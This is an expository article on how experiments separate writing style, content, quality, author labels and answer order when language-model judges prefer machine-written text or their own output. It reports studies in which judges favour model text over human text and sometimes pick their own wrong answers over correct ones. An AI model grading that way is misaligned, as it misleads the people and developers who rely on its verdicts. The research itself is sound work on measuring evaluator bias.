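# How experiments separate writing style, true authorship and author labels when language models favor machine text

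## What is mixed together when a language model prefers machine text

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and people now use them to judge text as well as produce it. They rank the answers of other models, grade essays, comment on research papers and recommend products. They often choose text written by a language model over text written by a person, and some also favor their own text over that of other models. The reason for these preferences is hard to establish because machine-written text usually differs from human text in several ways at once.

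Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models two descriptions of the same product, one from an e-commerce site and one written by a model from a list of the product's features. They asked which product to recommend, without telling the models who had written each description. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), includes the prompt, which requires a choice even if the products are "more or less functionally identical". The models mostly picked the product with the machine-written description.

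A language model that compares, scores or selects texts in this way is called a *judge*. The two descriptions it is given can differ in at least six ways.

| Factor | Meaning | How it might differ between two descriptions of a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Surface features that can change while the meaning stays the same: word choice, sentence form, layout | The model writes full, even sentences; the seller writes clipped phrases |
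| Content | The facts and claims in the text | Only one description mentions the warranty |
| Quality | How well the text does its job | One description is clearer about what the buyer gets |
| Predictability | How expected the wording is to a given language model | The seller uses an odd local word for the spout |
| True author | The person or model that actually produced the text, whatever anyone tells the judge | A seller wrote one, a model the other |
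| Label | A statement to the judge about who wrote the text, which may be true, false or withheld | The shop marks one description "AI-generated" |

The product study used a feature list to keep the content of the human and model descriptions equal, but the list can do this only roughly. In early trials, Laurito and colleagues found that the model's descriptions tended to overstate the product compared with the human ones, so the two differed in what they claimed as well as in style.

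To measure quality independently of the judge's own preferences, experimenters use a *gold judgment*, which can be a correct answer, a human rating or the verdict of a panel of other models. They measure predictability with *perplexity*, which is low when a given model predicts the text well. In a *blind comparison* the judge sees no author labels, while *swapped labels* attribute each text to the other text's author.

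For one judge and one pair of texts, the chance that the judge picks the machine text is then some function

p = f(style, content, quality, predictability, label, order),

where each of the first four entries stands for the difference between the two texts, and order means which text comes first. The true author is missing from the brackets.

### How authorship reaches a judge

Two terms from the study of cause and effect help explain the omission. A *mediator* is a step between a cause and its outcome, as when a drug lowers blood pressure and the lower pressure prevents a stroke. A *confounder* accompanies the supposed cause and separately affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for that of the supposed cause. The same factor can be either, depending on the question. Suppose models write clearer product descriptions than sellers do, and clearer descriptions are chosen more often.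 If the question is whether authorship matters, clarity is a mediator, because authorship affects the choice through it. If the question is whether machine *style* matters, clarity is a confounder, because it accompanies the style and affects the choice separately. Laurito and colleagues treat a gap in writing skill as a possible confounder because they wanted to measure the influence of what they call the "stylistic correlates of author-identity".

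Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a hiring example with the same structure. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender, and nothing else in the application reveals it, any remaining preference for one sex must come from something the employer can see, such as qualifications. Pearl calls this an indirect effect.

A language model that judges text receives only a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, and cannot observe how the text was written. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) describes how any reader responds to text. The writer's intentions shape the text, the reader perceives certain properties in it, and those perceptions produce the response, with no direct path from writer to response. So if a human seller and a model happened to write the same description word for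 word, a judge that saw no author labels would treat the two alike, apart from chance. True authorship can affect the judgment only through features of the text or through a label that someone attaches to it.

*Self-recognition* is a model's measured ability to tell its own text from that of others. In a blind test, a model identifies its own writing from the text itself, so self-recognition does not add a third way for authorship to affect its preference.

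An experiment that tries to measure the effect of true authorship with style held fixed can therefore measure only the effect of whatever cues the style manipulation left in place. Suppose an experimenter rewrites the model's description in the seller's clipped phrases and the judge still prefers it. The cause might be the order of the facts, a selling point the seller forgot, or a few phrases that survived the rewriting. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, a study of how author names in filenames affect judges' scores, Popov (2026) notes that a document's metadata is easy to scramble, but that invisible watermarks, favorite words and cadence are harder to remove.

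Rewriting can also add differences. *RATE* (2024) uses rewritten texts to estimate how much an attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects the scores given by a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). Language models can change the target attribute, but they sometimes change others too. One check is to rewrite the text a second time, changing the attribute back. If the rewriter changed only that attribute, the scores should return to their original values.

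*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) formalizes this distinction by dividing a text into the feature of interest and everything else. The *natural* effect of the feature includes whatever usually comes with it. The *isolated* effect is the average difference the feature makes when the rest of the text follows the same distribution with and without it. Estimating the isolated effect requires a description of the rest of the text, which involves a trade-off. A crude description omits things that matter, but a very detailed one nearly reveals whether the feature is present, which leaves few comparable texts with and without it. Authorship seems to be an extreme case because it is not a separate part of the text, so a complete description of the text would leave nothing for authorship to explain.

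### Two causes behind one percentage

In an invented example, a judge compares a model's description with a seller's for each of many kettles. The model's text is in its usual style and carries the true label "written by AI", while the seller's text has no label. The judge picks the model's text 70% of the time. The experimenter then has the same model restyle its text to sound like a seller and changes the label to "written by a person", and the share falls to 50%. Because the style and label changed together, nobody can tell how much of the 20-point drop came from each.

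A *factorial design* varies two or more factors in every combination, which lets the experimenter estimate each effect separately. Here that means adding the two missing combinations. Three quite different judges fit the original pair of results:

| How the model's text appears | Judge moved by style | Judge moved by the label | Judge moved only by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's style, "person" label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
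| Seller's style, "AI" label | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Machine style, "person" label | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Machine style, "AI" label | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The three differ only in the middle rows. The same model wrote the words in every row, so a change of true author cannot explain any of the differences.

Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, set out the arithmetic for two factors with two levels each. Let Y(s, l) be the share in each row, with s = 1 for machine style and l = 1 for the "AI" label. Style then has one effect under each label:

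under "person": Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
under "AI": Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

The *main effect* of style is the average of its effects under the two labels. The *interaction* is the second effect minus the first, which shows how much the effect of style depends on the label. For the judge moved by style, the two effects are 20 and 20, so the main effect is 20 points and the interaction is zero. For the judge moved by the label, both style effects are zero, and the label has a main effect of 20 points. The judge moved only by both together has style effects of 0 and 20, so the main effect of style is 10 points and the interaction is 20.

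A comparison without author labels would take less work, and it would probably distinguish a judge that responds to style from one that responds to labels. But a judge that favors machine text only when the style and the label are both present could also drop to 50% without labels, and the experimenter would mistake it for a judge that responds to labels alone.

When there is an interaction, the main effect also depends on how one weights the conditions. Zhao and Ding note that equal weights are a convention and that other weights may suit a practical question better. For the judge that adds points only when machine style and an "AI" label occur together, the style effect would be 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 points if nine in ten of the shop's descriptions carried an "AI" label, rather than the 10 points that equal weights give.

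The effect of an author label can vary widely between texts even when its average is small. Popov asked three current models to score four human-written documents from 0 to 10, changing only the name in the filename. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored files bearing its own family's name 0.10 points below files bearing a rival's, but the difference was +0.75 for an exam answer and −0.56 for a book extract. Because four documents are very few, Popov repeated the experiment with 90 machine-written texts. About 63% of the label-related variation was constant across texts for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only about 18% was for Sonnet, so most of the label's effect on Sonnet's scores depended on the text.

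### Reading a verdict

In a *pairwise choice*, the judge sees both texts and picks the better one. It can also score each text separately, and the two formats can give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 29 tasks 50 times each with two older OpenAI models. The models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but the models still picked winners in pairwise mode. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same task, though some of that may be order bias rather than chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A forced choice can make a slight preference look decisive, and a pairwise win rate does not convert directly into a difference in quality.

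Experimenters can measure a judge's preference more finely if they can see its token probabilities. Before producing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", which stood for the two texts, and rescaled them to sum to one. If "1" had probability 0.60 and "2" had 0.20, the judge's confidence in the first text would be 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This measure picks up a shift in confidence from 0.55 to 0.65, which a record of choices alone would miss. For single texts, they asked the judge for a rating from one to five and averaged the five possible ratings, each weighted by its probability.

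Pairwise verdicts in any format suffer from *order bias*, a judge's tendency to choose a text because it comes first or second. If the machine text always came first, a judge that favored the first text would appear to favor machine text. The standard remedy is to show every pair twice, once in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case in which swapping the texts changes which one the judge prefers. Detecting a flip conventionally requires both orders, because a single verdict looks the same whether the judge was responding to the text or to its position.

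Position bias is common, and its direction varies. In the product study, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first description 73% of the time. In the same researchers' test with paper abstracts, Qwen2.5 72B chose the first only 40% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order reversed the preference in 25% of pairs for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for a small Qwen 3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

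The order of the answers still affects newer judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 24.4% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted order-biased verdicts on a set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908, of which 794 consistently favored the second position and one the first, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, split much more evenly. Scoring with a rubric instead of choosing between pairs does not fully remove order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the rubric items affects judges' scores. Even the least biased judge changed its top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases when a balanced order replaced a fixed one.

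Showing both orders stops order bias from favoring either text, but it does not always recover the true preference. If being shown first adds ten percentage points to a text's chance of being picked, averaging the two orders gives the right answer. Laurito and colleagues describe a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of the text, and in the other 20% picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Across both orders, the choices based on position split evenly, so the judge picks machine text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, although it prefers machine text 90% of the time when it responds to the texts. A strong preference can therefore produce a result near 50%. Experimenters can instead set aside as ambiguous the pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order and report only the rest, as Panickssery and colleagues also did. That removes the dilution, but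 the remaining pairs may not be typical.

### Machine text in general and a model's own text

*Preference for machine text* means choosing model-written over human-written text, whichever model wrote it. *Self-preference* means that a judge favors text produced by the same model as itself. When GPT-4 chooses a GPT-4 summary over a journalist's, both descriptions fit. This overlap matters because all three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested showed the most self-preference when the alternative was a human summary. An experiment can separate the two only if the judge also compares its own text with another model's.

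Even then, the judge's own model may just be the better writer, and some judges give higher scores to everyone. Popov accounted for both by having three models score texts from all three, without author labels. The six pairings in which judge and writer differ show how high each judge tends to score and how well each writer tends to be scored. Those tendencies predict the score each judge would give its own family's text without self-preference, and self-preference is the actual score minus that prediction. It was +0.34 points out of ten for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.55 for Gemini 4 Argon and −0.28 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored its own family's writing lower than predicted.

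A judge could produce any of these figures without knowing whose text it was reading. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference and self-recognition so that either can exist without the other. For example, a model may favor its own text because it rates that kind of prose highly, even if it cannot identify the author.

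## Unlabelled comparisons between human and model text

The product study was one of three experiments that Laurito and colleagues ran with the same design. They collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote its own version of these texts. The same five models then judged each model's version against the human one, in both orders and without author labels.

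The writing models received different source material in each experiment. For products, a model received the title and the feature list, which GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's description. For abstracts, it received the paper without its abstract. It also had a word limit, because the models otherwise wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year, so the plot had to come from its training data. The film summaries are therefore the least well matched in content.

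The judges read descriptions and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. They were not asked which description was better written. Thirteen research assistants, six for each dataset, were given the same task with the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither group was told who had written each text.

| Texts | Written by | People chose the model's text | Language models chose it | Gap in points |
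|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

### The human baseline

Laurito and colleagues count only the last column as bias, because a judge should pick GPT-4's abstracts if they are better than the researchers'. They assume that any real sign of quality in the prose would sway people too, so the human rate sets an upper limit on what quality can explain. That leaves 17 points of bias for GPT-4's abstracts and none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human rate also helps separate a preference peculiar to models from a general appeal of machine prose, which would affect people as well.

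Treating the gap between human and model choices as bias assumes that people notice everything in a description that bears on the product. In the 2024 version of the study, Laurito and colleagues conceded that models might be "superhuman" shoppers, though they thought it more likely that machine prose triggers a bias. It also assumes that people have no irrelevant tastes. The human assistants chose the machine-written product descriptions only about a third of the time. If they disliked advertising copy for reasons unrelated to the product, the human rate is too low and the gap overstates the bias.

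The baseline can vary widely with the readers and the task. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people found a model's story more enjoyable than its human counterpart in 67% of ratings. Measured against that baseline, a judge that chose the machine story two-thirds of the time would show no bias.

The 2024 version also treated undecided answers inconsistently. It counted the assistants' "no preference" answers in the total but left out judges' answers that contained no clear choice. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, people picked the model's text in 114 of 249 comparisons (46%), or in 53% of the comparisons where they had a preference. If the published percentages follow the same rule, a similar correction would remove more than half of the 11-point gap for those abstracts. It would make little difference to the much larger gaps for products.

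*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal that published the study, raised two objections to the study's interpretation. Without author labels, the judges may be responding to stylistic regularities that current models favor rather than to the author's identity. Human texts, especially amateur ones, may also be less polished, so part of the apparent bias could be a difference in quality. Yu suggested adding human texts by expert writers.

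Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts typically write two of the three kinds of human text in the study, since sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers put a lot of work into abstracts. This is plausible, but they gave no evidence of who wrote the product descriptions in the study. They also pointed out that the human baseline is there to deal with differences in quality. They largely conceded the point about identity, accepting that the result could be a "halo effect" in which AI style makes the thing described seem better. They still consider this a defect, because the style of a description is poor evidence of a product's quality.

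Writing style may be better evidence about a paper. As the 2024 version notes, an abstract's style is a sample of the paper's style, so a judge could reasonably consider it.

### Separating the writer, the judge and their match

Because the same five models wrote and judged, each experiment yields a table with five writers and five judges. A cell holds the share of comparisons in which one judge chose one writer's text over the human text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three tables from the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices, and fitted an additive model to each:

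y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ·[i = j] + e(i, j)

Here y(i, j) is the share for writer i and judge j, and μ is the overall mean. The writer effect a(i) is high if judges generally favor that writer's text. The judge effect b(j) is high if that judge favors machine text, whichever model wrote it. The square bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ, the own-model term, is the extra share that judges give to their own text. The last term is the residual.

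In a complete table, γ is the average of the five diagonal cells, where models judge their own text, minus the average of the other twenty. Each model appears once as writer and once as judge on the diagonal, and four times in each role elsewhere, so the writer and judge effects contribute equally to both averages and cancel.

Comparing one judge's verdicts on its own text with its verdicts on other texts is easier, but it mixes self-preference with the quality of the writing. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with four families of open models, whose judges compared answers from every pair of families. The judges assessed answers from their own family but never their own output. Measured the easier way, the Qwen judge favored its family by 16.0 points and the Yi judge disfavored its family by 0.4. But Qwen's answers were the strongest overall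 and Yi's the weakest, and across the four families these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

Awuni and colleagues then held the writer fixed and varied the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both gained 7.6 points from the judge in their own family, and the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across all four families. The tables that Żatuchin rebuilt contain only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is too few to test for this family effect.

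Żatuchin used a *permutation test* to check whether the own-model term, γ, could be due to chance. If a match between writer and judge makes no difference, it should not matter which judge is labelled each writer's "own model". Five writers can be paired with five judges in 120 ways, and Żatuchin computed γ for each. On products, the diagonal cells, where writer and judge are the same model, averaged 0.788 and the others 0.775, so the true pairing's γ was +0.013. Of the 120 pairings, 29 gave a γ at least that large, so p = 29/120 = 0.24. The test needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed, but with five models p cannot be lower than 1/120.

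| Texts | Own-model term γ | Exact p | Smallest true term with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Paper abstracts | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Film summaries | +0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three pooled | +0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

In 4 of the 15 combinations of writer and dataset, the model that wrote the text was also the judge that chose it most often, compared with about 3 expected by chance. By contrast, every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Most of the preference in these data is therefore shared by the models. An extra preference of three points or less for a model's own text could still have gone undetected, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Popov's estimates for newer judges, which were calculated in a similar way, were larger, and were positive for some models and negative for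 others.

### Why more models help more than more trials

The answer is less decisive than one might expect from nearly 22,000 choices. Treating each choice as the unit of evidence puts the pooled own-model term 3.9 standard errors above zero, but Żatuchin rejects that result because the variance between cells is about four times what chance in the individual choices would produce. Some influence shifts all the choices in a cell together. For example, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, three runs of the same comparison gave shares of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70, while the number of unusable answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142.

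More trials cannot average this noise away, as the standard error of γ shows:

SE = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

Here k is the number of models, n the number of choices per cell, p the typical share and σ the noise that affects whole cells. Only the second term in the numerator shrinks as n grows. With Żatuchin's planning figures of σ = 0.037 and p = 0.7, five models and 200 choices per cell give a standard error of about 0.025. Raising the number of choices per cell to 3,000 reduces it only to 0.019 and requires 75,000 choices in total. Ten models with 200 choices per cell reduce it to 0.016 with only 20,000 choices. The chance of detecting a true term of 0.05 rises from 66% to 85% with the extra choices per cell, and to 92% with the extra models.

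Order bias can also change the result for a whole cell. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, judges chose the first text from 11% to 92% of the time. When Żatuchin removed the items on which a judge had picked the same position in both orders, the share in a cell moved by 0.145 on average and by 0.42 at most. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions, but only 26% of the other judges' verdicts on the same descriptions. Llama's raw share for its own text was 0.63, about 20 points below the other judges' average, which looks like a bias against its own writing. Without the position-driven items, its share was 0.83, about 2 points above theirs.

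Such distortions could hide an own-model effect or create a false one. In the four writers' rows that Żatuchin could check, they roughly cancelled out. The difference between own and other judges averaged −0.026 before the removal and −0.025 after it. Four rows out of fifteen is weak evidence that order bias is harmless here.

Żatuchin also declares a business interest from running Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Its business depends partly on whether models share one taste or each favor their own text. If they share one, a company can write a single text to suit them all. This interest is a reason to check the analysis, and anyone can do so because the counts are public.

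### When a model's own text repeats its own belief

Żatuchin applied the same test to an older table, from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), and got a different result. The researchers gave models factual questions, each with two background passages of roughly equal length, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model to help answer the question. The passages led to different answers, only one of them correct, so a model's answer showed which passage it had relied on. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each served as both writer and reader.

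The models relied heavily on the machine-written passages. In one set of questions, only the Wikipedia passage was right. GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly when given that passage alone, but only 18% when it also had a passage it had written.

Tan and colleagues scored preference for generated passages as (g − r)/(g + r), where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.595 when models read their own passages and 0.447 when they read those of other models, so the own-model term was +0.148. The exact p was 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest value possible with four models. Because shares run only from 0 to 1, half the width of this scale, the term equals about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 in the pooled data from Laurito and colleagues.

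Żatuchin's explanation is that a model's own passage also restates the answer the model would already give. A model that wrongly attributes a painting to Monet will probably write a passage that credits Monet. If it later gives the answer in that passage rather than the one in Wikipedia, it may be responding to the claim rather than the prose. This problem hardly arises in the product experiment, because both descriptions draw on the same facts.

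Tan and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation. They asked each model the questions without any passages and kept only those where its answer differed from the answers in both passages. In this subset, the score still averaged about 0.57 for a model's own passages and 0.47 for the others, so a stored answer seems to account for only about a third of the own-model term. The comparison is rough because each reader-writer pair has its own set of questions. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to the model itself. In the full data, passages by the other model in the same family scored 0.555, almost as high as a model's own, while passages from the other family scored 0.393.

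The film summaries may have a milder form of the same problem, since the models wrote the plots from memory. The summaries did produce the largest own-model term of the three datasets, but their table is also the noisiest, and the result could easily be chance.

### What can produce a blind preference

A more recent comparison shows the same gap between human raters and a model judge. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 115 participants and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated stories on eleven scales from one to five without knowing their source. The participants saw little difference, and rated the machine stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge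 rated the machine stories higher on all eleven scales and gave every one of them the top score for originality.

Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories, so it is a preference for machine text. The human baseline is also flawed, because many participants may have read human plots in machine prose. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. The human and machine stories were also written from different prompts, so they differed in subject as well as author.

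*StoryAlign* (2026) reports a similar pattern among reward models, which were much less accurate at picking the better story when one was human-written and the other machine-written than when models had written both. However, the human story counted as the right answer in every mixed pair, and the readers who enjoyed machine stories more would have disagreed with many of those answers. In blind tests on literary passages in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose machine text only about half the time, so the preference is not universal.

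When judges prefer machine text in a blind comparison, the result does not show whether style, quality or content is responsible. The 2024 version of the product study tried to test content on a small scale by using two writing prompts. One told the model to make the product attractive to buyers, and the other asked for a plain listing. When GPT-4 judged its own descriptions, it chose the machine text 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second, but Llama 3 70B's preference for GPT-4's text fell from 89% to 79%. Exaggeration does not seem to explain most of the preference. But the second prompt also withheld the product's title, so the comparison changed two things at once.

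Tan and colleagues traced part of the preference in their own data to incomplete human passages. Retrieval systems cut articles into passages of about 100 words, so the Wikipedia passages often broke off before completing a thought, while the generated ones were complete. The researchers had the models write longer passages and cut those to the same length. On one set of questions, Llama 2 13B's preference score fell from 0.61 to 0.26 when the cut came at the end of a sentence, and to 0.22 when it could come anywhere. More than half of that model's apparent preference for machine text disappeared when the machine text was as incomplete as the human text. The researchers discovered this only by altering the passages.

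## Designs that hold answer quality fixed

If a model solves a problem that a rival gets wrong, it should prefer its own answer when it later judges the two. A judge could even choose its own answer every time and still be fair, if that answer were always better. Panickssery and colleagues therefore reserve the term self-preference for cases where a judge rates its own text higher but human annotators see no difference in quality. Applying that definition requires a reference judgment of quality for each pair.

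In mathematics and code, answer quality can be judged by whether the answer is correct. For open-ended requests, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three models that were not among the judges under test. They measured bias as the share of comparisons in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which the panel chose it. When Qwen2.5 72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it chose its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself relative to the panel, even though it chose its own answers more often than Llama did.

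The panel is more reliable for averages than for single pairs. On 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model, the panel chose the large model's answer 66 times and human annotators chose it 63 times. They agreed on 74 pairs, but two judges choosing at random at those rates would agree on about 54.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, divide a judge's bias into two parts:

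bias = (1 − accuracy) × undeserved preference − accuracy × (1 − deserved preference)

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Deserved preference is the average probability that the judge assigns to its own answer in those cases, and undeserved preference is the average probability it assigns to its own answer when that answer is worse. The first term measures how much the judge favors its own worse answers, and the second measures how much it fails to favor its own better ones.

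Suppose a judge's answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons. It picks its own answer in 63 of those (a deserved preference of 0.9) and in 18 of the other 30 (an undeserved preference of 0.6). It has chosen itself 81 times when it should have done so 70 times, so its bias is 11 points:

0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11

If the judge's deserved preference fell to 0.74, the two terms would almost cancel, leaving a bias of about zero. The judge would still pick its own answer 18 times out of 30 when that answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study undeserved preference separately.

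Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured deserved and undeserved self-preference on 500 mathematics problems, a large set of multiple-choice factual questions and a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. To separate the two kinds of preference, the researchers used only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

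Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

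These figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 of 100 pairs, and it picks that answer in 88 of them. It also picks its own answer in 8 of the 10 pairs where that answer is wrong. Then 88 of its 96 votes for itself (92%) are deserved, even though its rate of undeserved preference is 80%.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

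A judge can show a high undeserved preference without favoring itself. The questions it got wrong are the ones it finds hard, and it may judge any answers to them badly. A judge that chooses at random will pick its own wrong answer half the time. If its answers are better in only 30% of comparisons, the formula gives it a bias of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20 points, even though it has no self-preference.

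Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
3. Find another model that also got the question wrong. Put its answer in place of the judge's, keep the reference answer, and record the probability again. If several models got it wrong, average over them.
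4. Subtract the second probability from the first. The difference is the extra preference for the judge's own wrong answer.

In open-ended tasks, an answer counts as "wrong" if the gold judge ranks it below the reference. The researchers average the differences over all questions and test whether the mean is above zero.

They applied the control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons in all. Two were the studies by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The third was the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models to recognize their own writing. The fourth was Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), which rewords answers to disguise their author. The table gives some of the results.

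| Judge | Task | Probability for own wrong answer | For another model's wrong answer | Extra, in points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
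| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Truthfulness | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 | 283 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

The first row is close to what the coin-flipping judge would produce. Chen, Wang and colleagues had measured a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model they tested. Its answers rarely beat those of its much larger opponent, but as a judge it gave them about even odds, the same as it gave other models' inferior answers. A judge that always picks the first text would produce the same numbers.

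Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the original effects remained statistically significant. The 89.6% averages the percentage reductions over 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge gave other models' wrong answers a higher probability than it gave its own. Adding up the percentage points instead gives much the same result. Over the 33 combinations in mathematics, code and factual questions, the judges gave their own wrong answers an average probability of about 40% and other models' wrong answers about 36%.

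The percentage removed can make the remaining effect seem smaller than it is, because measured self-preference includes every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, even votes expected by chance. For Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics, the control removes 63% of the measured preference but still leaves 20 points, based on only 20 cases.

With the control, the effect remains mainly in larger models and on factual questions, where 7 of 11 judges showed a significant extra preference for their own wrong answers. The control also changes which judges look worst. On code, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest undeserved preferences before the control and the highest extra preference after it.

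Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less undeserved preference on mathematics and factual questions when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues tested this proposed remedy on five judges, using their control, and got mixed results. The extra preference fell for all five on factual questions, but in mathematics it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

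### What the swap leaves uncontrolled

Two wrong answers to the same question can differ in almost every other way: one may be a careful argument with a small slip at the end, and the other may be nonsense. If Qwen2.5 72B writes more convincing wrong answers than the models that replace it, any judge might prefer them, and that preference would look like self-preference in the swap.

The news summaries suggest that this can matter, but in the opposite direction. When inferior summaries by newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-4's own inferior summaries, GPT-4 gave them a probability 18 points higher than its own on one set of articles and 23 points higher on another. GPT-4 may have underrated its own summaries, but the newer models' summaries may also have been better, even though they too were judged worse than the reference.

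Roytburg and colleagues checked for such mismatches. Across judges and tasks, the rate at which a judge beat the reference models correlated at 0.85 with the rate at which its replacements did. They also repeated the analysis on mathematics, code and factual questions, using only the two replacements closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They consider the results consistent with the main analysis, but some of the largest effects shrank. Qwen2.5 72B's extra preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points and Qwen2.5 32B's from 11.6 to 3.9, with standard errors of nearly 4 points. Part of the remaining effect may therefore come from stronger models writing more plausible mistakes.

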